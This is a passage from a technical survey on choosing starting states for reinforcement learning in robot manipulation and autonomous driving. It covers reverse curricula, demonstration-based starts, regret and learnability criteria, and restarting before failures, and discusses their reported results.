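Broad starts ensure that training visits difficult states, but the controller learns little from a state if every episode from it ends the same way. In many tasks the natural reward is 1 for success and 0 for anything else, so a robot arm that has to put a ring over a peg gets no reward for coming close. An untrained controller that starts far from the peg fails every time, and training stalls as it did in Kakade and Langford's row of 50 states.

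Engineers can add a reward for getting closer to the goal, but the controller may then learn the wrong behavior. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a reward for bringing the ring near the bottom of the peg. The controller learns to set the ring down beside the peg and never learns to lift it over the top first. They keep the simple reward and instead change the starting states to ones from which the controller sometimes succeeds.

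### Why mixed outcomes help

Suppose the program runs $n$ episodes from one start. Let $R_i$ be the reward of episode $i$, $\bar R$ the average reward, and $g_i$ the change in the parameters that would make the actions of episode $i$ more likely. A common estimate of the policy gradient is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(R_i-\bar R\bigr)\,g_i$$

If all the episodes fail, every $R_i$ equals $\bar R$ and the estimate is zero. The same happens if they all succeed. When the controller succeeds from a start with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ episodes include both successes and failures is

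$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

For four episodes this is 88% at $p=0.5$, 34% at $p=0.1$ or $0.9$, and 4% at $p=0.01$. The most useful starts change as the controller improves, so a fixed start distribution will not match them for long. A curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that gets harder as the learner improves.

### Reverse curriculum generation

Florensa and colleagues build the curriculum backwards from the goal. An earlier version of their paper, *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Robotic Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning*, gives the intuition that many robot tasks are easier to undo than to do. Pulling a ring off a peg is simple, for example, and the states the ring passes through make good starts for learning to put it on.

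The list of starts initially contains a single state in which the task is complete. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a start from the list, reset the robot to it, and apply 50 random actions. Add every state visited to the list, and continue until it holds 10,000 states.
2. Draw 200 of these states at random, and add 100 starts that were useful in earlier rounds.
3. Train the controller from these 300 starts with five policy-gradient updates.
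4. Keep the starts from which the controller succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and go back to the first step.

Adding random numbers directly to the joint angles could leave the hand inside another object, whereas any state the robot reaches by moving is physically possible. Training includes the 100 older starts because a controller can forget how to finish a task while it practises the beginning.

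The success rates in the last step are rough estimates. Each update uses 50,000 time steps, so if every episode ran to its limit of 500 steps, the five updates would contain 500 episodes, fewer than two per start. Florensa and colleagues accept this because separate test runs would greatly increase the number of time steps needed.

The method requires one known goal state, a simulator that can reset to any state, and random actions that can lead from the goal to all the relevant starts and back. Many assembly tasks meet the last condition, but the polymerisation reactor described earlier does not, because no sequence of random valve settings turns polymer back into raw material.

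#### Results on the ring and the key

Training with starts drawn uniformly from the area around the goal reached a success rate of about 10% on the ring task and 2% on a task in which the arm inserts and turns a key. The reverse curriculum produced controllers that succeeded from a wide range of distant starts. Taking random steps from all recent starts, without the 10–90% filter, slowed learning but still worked better than uniform starts.

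Uniform starts had another weakness in a simulated maze, where some controllers learned to reach the goal from only one side. Few early episodes succeeded, and when those few all came from the same side, training pushed the controller to move in the direction they had taken, wherever it was. Starts clustered around the goal make this less likely.

The test starts also came from random walks away from the goal, but much longer ones. Of the 39,530 states in the ring test set, 14% already have the ring on the peg, so a controller could score 10% just by completing nearly finished placements. Every test start is motionless, as in training. The experiment therefore shows that the curriculum makes a hard task learnable, but it provides little evidence about starts that random steps would not produce.

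Another weakness of the method is that it expands in all directions from the goal, even if the deployment starts lie in only one of them. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, also point out that the starts in any one round may be a biased sample, so the controller overfits to them or the expansion slows down. They therefore train several controllers at once, each with a critic (a network that estimates future reward), and periodically exchange the critics.

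### Starting partway through a demonstration

Random actions seldom lead to states that take skill to reach, such as a plug held firmly and upright between three fingers. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) therefore takes its starting states from a recorded demonstration, working backwards from the end. This also concentrates training on states that a competent controller visits, which the mismatch ratio in the previous section favours.

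Resetting to demonstration states at random may not be enough. Tao, Shukla and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency*, gave a simulated robot five demonstrations and counted the training steps it needed to succeed almost every time from the demonstrations' five starting states. With resets spread uniformly along the demonstrations, it did not reach that success rate within a million steps. When all the reset points moved backwards together, it took about 415,000 steps. Moving each demonstration's reset point back separately, as soon as the controller succeeded repeatedly from it, cut this to 335,000. Adding shorter time limits for starts near the goal cut it further, to about 241,000.

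Tao and colleagues add a second stage because a controller that succeeds from five starts is not yet very useful. They draw a fixed sample of starts from the task's full range and give the highest priority to those from which the controller sometimes succeeds, then to those from which it never succeeds, and finally to those it has mastered. The program also revisits starts it has not tried for a while. The second stage improved results most when there were few demonstrations. With many demonstrations, the first stage alone produced a controller that worked from more of the range.

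#### DemoStart

Bauza, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DemoStart*, combine both stages in one procedure. They trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered hand, using a success-only reward and between 2 and 60 demonstrations per task. To choose a start, the program takes one ordinary start of the task, then divides a demonstration into eight equal parts and picks a state from each. It tries these nine starts in order, from the beginning of the task to the end, with four episodes each:

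- If all four episodes fail, the program moves on to the next, easier start.
- If all four succeed, it draws a new set of starts.
- If the outcomes are mixed, it trains on 50 episodes from that start.

The procedure tries the hardest starts first so that, once the controller can grasp by itself, it no longer trains from starts in which the object is already in the hand. People who control a robot hand remotely often hold objects awkwardly, and a controller that trains from those states practises correcting a bad grip instead of learning a good one.

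Bauza and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a task in which the hand picks up a plug and inserts it into a socket.

| Training starts | Success in simulation, % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task starts only | 0 |
| 80% random demonstration states, no filter | 0 |
| The same mixture, only starts with at least one success | 0 |
| The same mixture, only starts with mixed outcomes | 97.2 |
| Full DemoStart, hardest starts first | 99.6 |

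Keeping every start with at least one success left the result at 0%. The mixed-outcome filter, which differs only in also discarding starts from which the controller always succeeds, raised it to 97.2%. In this task, at least, practice on mastered starts seems to have crowded out practice on the others.

DemoStart never copies the recorded actions, so poor demonstrations do little harm. None of the 20 plug demonstrations shows the complete task. Twelve begin with the plug already upright, and eight show only how to turn it upright. In a task where the robot puts a screwdriver into a cup, the median demonstration took 93.2 seconds and the trained controller took 3.5 seconds.

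The method takes a lot of computation because it discards most of the episodes it simulates. The filter can also select unhelpful starts. If success from a start depends on luck, the outcomes stay mixed however good the controller is, and the program keeps training there. An engineer could also use a criterion other than difficulty, such as weighting demonstration states by how close they come to an accident.

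Bauza and colleagues then trained a camera-based controller to imitate the simulated one and ran it on a real robot. It lifted the plug in 97% of attempts, turned the cube in 97% and inserted the plug in 64%. A controller trained to imitate more than 2,000 real demonstrations per task lifted the plug in 64% of attempts and inserted it in 2%.

### OmniReset

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniReset, which prepares a large and varied collection of starts before training and draws from it at random throughout. The method uses neither demonstrations nor a curriculum. The engineer specifies the object to move, its goal positions and the robot's workspace.

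The program first computes 1,000 ways to grasp the object. It also places the object at the goal and knocks it loose with small random forces, which yields partly assembled states such as a peg halfway into its hole. From these it builds four kinds of start:

- Reaching: the object lies in a random pose on the table, and the gripper is anywhere in the workspace.
- Near the object: the object lies on the table, and the gripper is close to one of the computed grasps, either open or closed.
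- Stable grasp: the gripper holds the object at a random place in the air.
- Near the goal: the object is partly assembled, and the gripper is at or near one of the computed grasps.

Before training, the program checks each start for collisions, runs the simulator for a few steps to let the objects settle, and rejects physically impossible starts, which produce violent, unrealistic motion that disrupts learning. The remaining starts go into one pool. Each episode draws from this pool with equal probability, so each kind of start appears in proportion to the number of valid states it contributed.

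*GOTT* (2026), which trains several robot hands to handle objects, also uses stored valid states. It picks a valid pair of object pose and hand position, then moves both together by up to five centimetres in each horizontal direction and turns them by any angle. Since the hand and the object keep their relative position, one valid grasp provides many starts. The 4,096 parallel simulations also begin at different points in their six-second episodes, which varies the phases of the task in each batch but adds no new starts.

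OmniReset does not prescribe how the robot should get from one kind of state to another. In a task where the robot inserts a drawer into a cabinet, the trained controller flips the drawer over and pushes it in without ever grasping it firmly. Training from stable-grasp starts therefore did not force the controller to use a grasp the task didn't require.

Besides success, the reward includes small terms for moving the gripper towards the object and the object towards the goal. Each term has a tenth of the weight of success, and the terms stay the same for every task. Yin and colleagues report that moderate changes to the weights make little difference.

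#### Comparison with demonstration-based methods

Yin and colleagues tested six tasks, including peg insertion, screwing a leg into a table and the drawer task. In the hard version of each, the object starts anywhere in an area of about 40 by 30 centimetres and the goal position varies. In the easy version, the goal is fixed and the starting area is 2 by 2 centimetres, about 1/300 of the size.

Three other methods each received 100 successful demonstrations. One adds an imitation term to ordinary reinforcement learning and always begins from reaching starts. Another starts from random demonstration states and rewards the robot for following the demonstration. The third, modelled on DemoStart and similar methods, chooses which demonstration states to start from based on how successful the controller is from them.

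OmniReset achieved high success rates in every task when tested from reaching starts, where the robot must do the whole task. The other methods made some progress on the three easy versions for which the paper shows results, but little on the hard ones. In the leg task, they could often finish from states near the goal but could not complete the full sequence.

For the perturbation test, Yin and colleagues started the system in states from the demonstrations and pushed it away from them with increasing force. OmniReset's success rate barely changed, while that of the other methods dropped quickly. This fits how the controllers were trained. A small push moves the system off the narrow paths that the demonstrations cover but usually leaves it in the broad region from which OmniReset trains. The test therefore shows the benefit of wide coverage, but it clearly tests extrapolation only for the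 other methods.

Two ablations used the hard leg task. Restricting the grasps to a narrower range slowed learning and lowered the final success rate. With fewer parallel simulations, the controller still learned from starts near the goal, but it succeeded from reaching starts only when many simulations ran in parallel. Yin and colleagues suggest that large batches stop the controller from forgetting what it has learned while many of its starts still end in failure. Neither ablation removed any of the four kinds of start, so how much each kind contributes is unknown.

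#### What the real-robot results can show

Yin and colleagues trained a camera-based controller for the real robot on 80,000 simulated runs of the OmniReset controller and compared it with one that imitated 100 real demonstrations.

| Task | OmniReset in simulation, % | Camera version in simulation, % | Camera version on real robot, % | Of which at first try, % | Imitation on real robot, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
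| Peg insertion | 95.0 | 55.5 | 85.4 | 22.0 | 2.4 |
| Leg twisting | 93.9 | 43.7 | 56.4 | 43.6 | 1.8 |
| Drawer insertion | 89.6 | 84.0 | 15.4 | 5.8 | 1.9 |

The percentages correspond to 35 successes in 41 attempts for the peg, 31 in 55 for the leg and 8 in 52 for the drawer. If the imitation controller had the same number of attempts, its results would correspond to one success per task.

These results do not isolate the effect of the choice of starts, because the two camera controllers also differ in the amount of data (80,000 runs against 100), its source and the type of network. Bauza and colleagues' imitation controller also reached only 2% at insertion with about 20 times as many demonstrations, though on a different robot with a different hand, so more human data might not have closed the gap. A fairer test would train the same network on 80,000 simulated runs from each of two controllers,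 one trained from broad starts and one from narrow starts.

The scoring also favours persistence, because the robot worked continuously without resets and an attempt counted as a failure only if a person had to step in. Most of the peg successes came after a dropped or misplaced peg. These successes are still relevant to starting states, because each new try began wherever the last one went wrong, and the controller often recovered from there.

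On the drawer task, the camera controller succeeded 84% of the time in simulation but 15% in reality. Yin and colleagues attribute such failures to small differences between how the simulated and real arms move. Training from more varied starts would not correct those differences.

### Factory assembly with varied part positions

Robots in factories usually avoid the problem of varied starts because fixtures hold every part in exactly the same place. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained an arm to insert pegs and mount gears whose positions vary, with clearances of about half a millimetre. They compared three ways of choosing the height at which a peg starts:

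- No curriculum: the peg always starts 10 millimetres above the hole.
- Standard reverse curriculum: it starts 10 millimetres inside the hole, and the start moves up whenever the controller succeeds more than 80% of the time.
- Sampling-based curriculum: the height is random between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit stays at 10 millimetres above the hole, and the lower limit rises from 10 millimetres inside it as the controller improves.

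The controller trained without a curriculum inserted the peg in 66.8% of simulated trials, compared with 32.4% for the standard reverse curriculum and 88.6% for the sampling-based version. Tang and colleagues think the controller trained with the standard curriculum overfitted to pegs already in the hole, where the walls guide the movement. When the peg starts above the hole, it touches nothing, and the controller has to find the opening first. The sampling-based version includes some of these harder starts from the beginning of training.

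On a real arm, the controllers from *IndustReal* completed 100 of 120 insertions from random starting positions. When the robot also had to find, pick up and carry each part, so that every insertion began wherever the previous stage had left the part, it completed 107 of 120.

Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2025), in *Refinery*, start from controllers that have already stopped improving. They observe that a controller with an 80% success rate does not fail one time in five from everywhere, but succeeds reliably from some positions and fails from others. They fit a statistical model that predicts the success rate $\mu(\theta)$ from each starting position $\theta$ of the part, along with the uncertainty $\sigma(\theta)$ of the prediction. The best of their three rules for further training picks the position that maximises

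$$\mu(\theta)+2\,\sigma(\theta)$$

The paper describes this as focusing on uncertain starts. The formula also gives high priority to starts with a high predicted success rate, and low priority to those from which the controller is known to fail. Like the other methods in this section, it keeps training close to what the controller can do.

In *Refinery*, average success in simulation over 100 two-part assemblies rose from 80.5% to 91.5%, with the largest gains on the hardest assemblies. The paper includes no comparison with continued training from uniform starts for the same time, but the original training had levelled off, so extra training alone probably does not explain the gain. In real trials with ten assemblies, successes rose from 76 to 92 out of 100.

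A robot that already holds a part can also choose where the learned controller takes over. In *Refinery*, the program records which of 1,000 simulated starts succeed and moves the part to where successes are densest. Combined with the further training, this raised real-world successes to 97 out of 100. In a separate simulated test on assemblies with more parts, choosing the deployment start without further training raised average success per step from 83.6% to 94.5%, about as much as the further training did (94.4%). Such gains matter because seven independent steps that each succeed 85% of the time will all succeed only 32% of the time.

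### Does the order of the starts matter?

Results seem to conflict on whether starting states need an order. Resetting to random demonstration states in no set order scored 0% in Bauza and colleagues' test and did not succeed within a million steps in Tao and colleagues' test. But OmniReset, which also draws its starts in no set order, solved every simulated task.

The reward is part of the explanation. With a success-only reward, as in DemoStart, a start from which the controller always fails contributes nothing to training. OmniReset's small rewards for getting closer make such starts at least partly useful. *IndustReal* also rewards aligning the parts, which may explain why training without a curriculum still reached 66.8% there.

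The amount of computation also differs. Tao and colleagues stopped after a million steps, while OmniReset trained for 8 to 24 hours on four data-centre graphics processors. In OmniReset's ablation, broad starts were not enough when few simulations ran in parallel. With many, the controller learned to succeed first from states near the goal and then from states farther and farther away, although nobody had imposed that order.

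The comparison between OmniReset and the curriculum over demonstration states changes two things at once. The curriculum ordered its starts but drew them from only 100 recorded paths, while OmniReset drew from a much wider range without ordering them. OmniReset's advantage on the hard tasks may come entirely from the wider range.

This evidence suggests that ordering the starts mainly saves computation, though with a success-only reward or a small budget it can determine whether training works at all. The *IndustReal* result is also a reason not to leave out the hard starts at first. A direct test of ordering would train two controllers on OmniReset's stored starts, one with starts drawn at random and the other with starts selected by DemoStart's filter, using the same reward and number of simulated steps for both.

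### Faster learning is not wider generalisation

Florensa and colleagues note that a controller optimal for one start distribution is also optimal for any other that covers the same starts. With unlimited training and a flexible enough network, a curriculum over a fixed range would therefore change only how quickly the controller learns. Most of the experiments measure this learning speed, because their test starts come from the range that training is meant to cover.

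| Method | Test starts | Outside the training range? |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse curriculum | Long random walks from the goal | No |
| Tao and colleagues' two stages | The task's full range | No |
| DemoStart | Ordinary task starts | No |
| *Refinery* | The range of part positions used in training | No |
| OmniReset | Reaching starts, and demonstration states after a push | Mainly for the methods it is compared with |
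| *IndustReal* | The training range, and wider ranges | Yes, for the final method only |

In *IndustReal*, the gear controller succeeded in 82.0% of trials within its training range. Its success rate was lowest, at 67.9%, when the position of the gear's shaft varied twice as much as in training. Tang and colleagues did not run this test on controllers trained with the other curricula, so the results do not show that the choice of curriculum affected performance outside the training range.

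Faster learning can still help indirectly with unseen starts. If it makes training from difficult states practical, an engineer can include more of the deployment range in training and leave fewer starts unseen. To test whether a curriculum also improves control outside the range covered in training, researchers would have to train controllers with and without a curriculum until they succeed equally often within that range, and then compare them outside it.

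## Choosing starts where the controller fails or nearly fails

Once a controller succeeds from most starts, it learns little from more practice there, so an engineer may prefer to train it from starts where it still does badly. Developers used to pick such starts by hand. Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing program that Sony AI presented in 2022, practised overtaking and other race situations that its developers had set up. *TerraZero* (2026), which covers training in simulated traffic, describes hand-made driving scenarios as laborious and inevitably incomplete. A program can search for weak spots instead, but it needs a definition of a weak spot, and the common definitions differ.

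### Four criteria on one example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. Full braking, at 8 metres per second squared, stops it in 25 metres. Gentle braking, at half that rate, takes 50 metres. The controller decides once, at the start of the episode, to brake fully if the lorry is less than 40 metres away and gently otherwise. This rule fails when the lorry is between 40 and 50 metres away, because gentle braking is too weak to stop the car in time. The penalty is the speed at which the car hits the lorry, or zero if it stops in time.

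| Distance at start, m | Impact speed, m/s | Gap left after stopping, m | Largest change in impact speed if the start moves 1 m | Lowest possible impact speed, m/s | Regret, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | crash | 0.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 26 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 39 | 0 | 14 | 8.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 42 | 8.0 | crash | 0.5 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each criterion selects a different row. Cost is highest at 10 metres, where no braking could prevent the crash. The narrowest success is at 26 metres, where the car stops with one metre to spare. The outcome is least stable at 39 metres, because starting one metre farther away turns a comfortable stop into a crash. Regret is highest at 42 metres, where the car crashes although full braking would have left a gap of 17 metres.

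Regret is the gap between the controller's cost and the lowest cost that any controller could achieve from the same start:

$$\text{regret}_\pi(s_0)=C_\pi(s_0)-\min_{\pi'}C_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

*TRACED* (2025) gives the same definition with rewards in place of costs. In the example, only the start at 42 metres both exposes the flaw and gives the controller better behaviour to learn. The other criteria are still useful. If the brakes wore down a little, the start at 26 metres would be the first of the currently safe starts to end in a crash. A search around 39 metres would soon find the flaw.

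### Why the worst starts can be useless

A program that always trains from the start where the controller does worst tends to settle on starts where no controller can succeed. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car and an adversary, a program that picks the hardest conditions for the current controller. The adversary can choose an extreme snowstorm and a high initial speed, so that the car loses its grip whatever the controller does. Every controller gets the same result there, so training can't improve it, and the controller never practises in the milder weather that it could learn to handle. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, also note that choosing by the worst result often produces unsolvable tasks.

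Regret avoids this problem because it is zero wherever the controller already does as well as possible, even if it crashes. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, the controller with the smallest maximum regret succeeds wherever success is possible. Suppose that every success scores between 75 and 100, every failure scores between −1 and 0, and some controller succeeds from every solvable start. That controller's regret is at most 25, the gap between the worst and best success. A controller that fails from a solvable start has a regret of at least 75 there, so it cannot have the smallest maximum regret.

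Judging controllers by their worst score gives no such assurance. Every controller fails from an impossible start, so one that scores 0 there can rank above one that scores −1, even if the first also fails from starts that the second solves.

Even exact regret can misdirect training. Two starts may give identical sensor readings but require opposite actions, so no single controller can bring the regret of both to zero. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that an adversary that maximises regret ends up choosing only starts whose regret cannot fall. Learning then stagnates, although the controller could still improve on other starts.

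### Estimating the best achievable result

A formula gives the best achievable result for a braking car, but for most robots that result is unknown. A common substitute, maximum Monte Carlo, takes the highest reward obtained from the starting state so far in training and subtracts the reward that a critic predicts for the current controller, averaged over the episode. Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results exceed the critic's predictions and ignores the shortfalls.

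Rutherford and colleagues tested both substitutes on a simulated robot that navigates mazes with a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 mazes with evenly spread success rates and compared each maze's score with its learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. Learnability is highest when the controller succeeds half the time. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but also gave high scores to many mazes that the robot had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic is the cause, because it has to predict rewards from a very limited view of the maze. Regret itself worked well in settings where they could compute it exactly.

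Maximum Monte Carlo has a further weakness when only success earns a reward. It can't distinguish an impossible start from a difficult one where training has never succeeded, because the highest reward so far is zero in both cases.

Another approach is to compare the controller with other controllers. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searches for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays a football video game. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and stores a starting situation for each combination of cell and reference controller. It then alters stored situations at random and keeps an altered one if it increases TiZero's regret, the gap between the reference's result and TiZero's. Unless it is due to luck, a positive gap proves that a better result was achievable. The true regret may be larger, because the references are not perfect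 either. Samvelyan uses the search to diagnose a finished program, not to retrain it.

So and colleagues estimate only whether success is possible at all. In the braking example this would be enough, because the lowest possible cost is zero from every solvable start, so cost and regret are equal there. If the dynamics are deterministic, one safe run proves that a start is solvable. A crash proves nothing, because a better controller might have avoided it. They therefore train a classifier on a mixture of stored successes and current runs. For a start among the stored successes, its output approaches

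$$1-(1-p)\,\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\rho}{\alpha\,d+(1-\alpha)\,\rho}$$

where $p$ is the current controller's chance of success, $\alpha$ is the share of stored successes in the mixture, and $d$ and $\rho$ are the densities of the start among stored successes and current runs. With $\alpha=0.5$ and equal densities, a start that the controller once solved but now always fails from still gets 0.5. An impossible start gets zero.

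Their method, feasibility-guided exploration, mixes three kinds of start: ordinary ones, ones that the classifier currently rejects (in case some are solvable), and solvable ones from which the controller is now likely to fail. On simulated tasks that include hopping, driving and flying, it kept the system safe from over 50% more of the difficult starts than the best earlier method did. In the hopping task, the robot must not fall through a small gap between two platforms. Once the robot was safe everywhere else, the method placed about a third of its starts at the gap. So and colleagues allow a "start" to include conditions such as the grip of the road, so the method also covers some changes in dynamics.

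### Starting where episodes end early

Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, use closeness to failure, which needs no estimate of the best result. Their method, AuxSS, takes its candidate starts from demonstrations and gives each the same weight at first. It then repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a demonstration state with a probability proportional to its weight, and reset the simulator to it.
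2. Train for one episode and record its length $L$.
3. Set the weight of that state to $\max\bigl((H-L)/H,\ \delta\bigr)$, where $H$ is the time limit and $\delta$ is a small minimum, and move the weights of nearby states towards the same value.

With a limit of 500 steps, a start whose episode ends after 50 steps gets a weight of 0.9, and one whose episode lasts 450 steps gets 0.1. A minimum weight keeps every state in use. The reasoning is that if many actions from a state soon lead to failure, the controller needs more training from that state to find the few that don't.

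The test is a maze called Lava Bridge, in which a narrow passage between two pits of lava connects two large areas. Touching the lava ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for approaching the goal. Mehra and colleagues drew AuxSS's starts from 150 expert states, about as many as one demonstration contains, and trained each method for 300,000 steps with 25 random seeds. They tested the controllers from the maze's ordinary starts and from a separate set of starts elsewhere in the maze.

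AuxSS learned faster than the other methods and did better from the unfamiliar starts. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that explores by acting partly at random, did not learn to reach the goal in the available time. A method that learned only from recorded data did well from the ordinary starts but much worse from the unfamiliar ones. Two methods that combine demonstrations with practice did no better than AuxSS even with 15 times as many expert samples. However, AuxSS had an advantage in these comparisons because it could reset the simulator to states in the middle of the maze and the other methods could not.

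Two further versions keep the same resets and change only the weighting rule. One drew demonstration states uniformly, and the other favoured states near the goal at first, then gradually moved towards uniform sampling. Both learned far more slowly, failed to produce good controllers within 300,000 steps, and did much worse from the unfamiliar starts. A third version fixed the weights in advance by measuring how soon random actions led to disaster. It initially learned faster than AuxSS, but its performance from unfamiliar starts later declined. Which states are dangerous evidently changes as the controller improves, so the program has to keep updating the weights.

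This is better evidence about extrapolation than most of the curriculum experiments provide, because the test starts differed from the training starts. But it comes from a single maze that suits the rule unusually well, since episodes end early in the difficult part of the task. Episode length would be a poor guide to difficulty in a task where the controller usually fails by getting stuck, because those episodes run to the time limit and their starts get the lowest possible weight. If reaching the goal also ends an episode, the start of a quick success gets the same high weight as the start of a quick crash.

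### The instability criterion

Parsa, Zare Moayedi and colleagues (2023), in *Where2Start*, start each episode where they consider the controller least stable. Their score for a start is

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta V_\pi(s_0)\rVert}{\lvert V_\pi(s_0)\rvert}$$

where $V_\pi(s_0)$ is the predicted reward and $\theta$ stands for the controller's parameters. The program computes the score at a sample of states, fits a statistical model to estimate it everywhere else, and starts from the state with the highest estimate, or from the least certain one if the model is still too uncertain.

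This score measures how strongly a small change in the controller would affect the result from a given start, because the gradient is taken with respect to the controller's parameters. Despite its name, it does not measure whether a small change in the start would change the outcome. Dividing by the predicted reward also inflates the score wherever that reward is near zero.

The method needed half as many samples as random starts on a pendulum and an eighth as many on a simulated swimmer, but computation time per episode rose 15-fold and 95-fold, respectively. The method makes sense only if samples are much harder to get than computation, as on real hardware, where resetting to an arbitrary state is also hardest.

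### Choosing recorded traffic scenes

In driving, the starting state includes every vehicle's position and speed, and a scene also includes the road layout and the goals. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, compared seven criteria for choosing among real scenes recorded by Waymo. One controller drives all the cars in a scene. The program scores each scene after running it, replays high-scoring scenes more often, and revisits scenes it has not used recently because old scores become unreliable.

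With 1,000 training scenes, controllers trained using the best criteria reached 99% success on unseen scenes a billion steps earlier than with uniform sampling, and training time fell by 77%. With 80,000 scenes, choosing scenes by learnability reduced the number of steps by 72%. A simple rule that favours crowded scenes did equally well at that size but not with the smaller collections.

The criteria chose different scenes, as they did in the braking example. Estimates of regret increasingly favoured dense traffic, while learnability shifted towards scenes with few cars. This is partly because the program computes the success rate across all the cars in a scene. One failure between two cars gives a learnability of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, while one failure among 20 gives only $0.95\times0.05\approx0.05$, however serious the mistake. One estimate of regret, which counts results worse than predicted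 as well as better ones, favoured scenes with many collisions and was barely better than uniform sampling with 1,000 scenes.

Koprulu and colleagues also tried scoring scenes by how far the cars deviated from the recorded human driving. This sped up learning, probably because early deviations indicate a difficult scene. It did not make the driving more human, because choosing different scenes does not change what the reward encourages.

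### Going back to before the mistake

Most of each scene goes smoothly for a controller that already drives well, so choosing whole scenes may be too coarse. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead restarts inside a failed run. It begins with a controller trained on 100 billion transitions, where a transition is one vehicle taking one step, and trains it on one billion more. The original training varied the rewards for safety, comfort and speed, so the same network can be set to drive cautiously, normally or aggressively.

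CounterPlay works in five stages:

1. **Find a failure.** The cars drive in simulation while the program stores the full state every half second. A car fails if it collides, leaves the road or runs out of time.
2. **Pick an earlier state.** The program looks at stored states from 0.5 to 6 seconds before the failure and finds the critic's highest prediction among them. It sets a threshold halfway between that value and the prediction at the failure, then takes the latest stored state that reaches the threshold. If the prediction fell from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, it restarts from the last state with at least 0.5.
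3. **Retry in other styles.** The failed car drives on from that state in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars react. The program also repeats the original style for comparison.
4. **Verify.** A retry counts only if the car reaches its goal without a collision or leaving the road, and no other vehicle has a new or earlier accident because of it. The best retry must then succeed again with fresh random numbers.
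5. **Distil.** The network learns to produce the successful retry's action probabilities under its normal setting. Ordinary training continues alongside.

About 41% of the searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those passed verification.

Wei and colleagues tested the controller on BehaviorBench, a simulated driving benchmark with eight kinds of surrounding traffic. A drive scores zero if the car misses its goal, causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and how well the car keeps to its lane. The score rose from 58.53 to 66.61 on 1,000 tasks with a lot of interaction between vehicles, and from 66.80 to 75.94 on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. A billion transitions of ordinary training brought the scores only to 58.69 and 68.20.

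The variants reveal how much of this comes from the choice of start. All of them used the same budget.

| Training after the first 100 billion transitions | Score on interactive tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 58.5 |
| More ordinary training | 58.7 |
| Scenes chosen by learnability, adapted from Koprulu and colleagues | 58.8 |
| Restart 0.8 seconds before each failure, then ordinary training | 58.5 |
| CounterPlay without a change of style | 59.8 |
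| CounterPlay, always restarting 1 second before failure | 62.8 |
| CounterPlay, always restarting 3 seconds before failure | 65.2 |
| CounterPlay, always restarting 5 seconds before failure | 64.6 |
| Copying the aggressive style, with no search for failures | 65.4 |
| CounterPlay | 66.6 |

Restarting just before a failure did not help by itself. Most of this controller's failures are timeouts, in which it keeps giving way or waits too long for a gap, and a car that restarts with the same driving style tends to hesitate again. Restarting there helps only if training can find a better way to continue. When it can, the choice of restart point also matters, and results were 1.4 to 3.8 points better when the critic chose it than when the interval was fixed.

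In the row for the aggressive style, training the controller to drive more aggressively, without looking at any failures, achieved most of CounterPlay's gain in score. But it raised the share of drives with a collision that was the car's fault from 3.8% to 4.5%, while CounterPlay lowered it to 2.6%. The search through failures therefore contributed more to safety than to the score. The original controller scores 69.9 when simply switched to its aggressive setting. CounterPlay scores 73.6 in that setting, with fewer than half as many at-fault collisions.

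### Generating new scenarios from a diagnosis

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the result of a drive doesn't show precisely enough what the controller needs to practise. Two collisions can receive the same score even though the controller detected the hazard too late in one and detected it but hesitated in the other. SPHINX therefore measures, during a run, which parts of the image influence the steering, whether those parts matter for driving, how uncertain the chosen action is, and how abruptly the controls change.

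A model that can interpret images and text turns this evidence into a written diagnosis, and a language model plans new scenarios that provoke the same weakness. The program discards scenarios that the simulator cannot run, that violate physics, or that make a collision unavoidable because background traffic breaks the rules so badly. The controller then trains on its original data and the remaining scenarios.

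Do and colleagues compared SPHINX with ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, two earlier methods that use language models to write dangerous scenarios. The table gives the average success rate over five kinds of scene, including sudden braking and cars cutting in.

| Driving controller | Before, % | ChatScene, % | LLM-Attacker, % | SPHINX, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22.1 | 41.9 | 57.5 | 85.7 |
| TransFuser | 31.0 | 49.8 | 65.3 | 88.3 |
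| TCP | 37.1 | 54.4 | 70.1 | 93.4 |
| RAP-ResNet | 30.8 | 52.9 | 68.2 | 92.1 |

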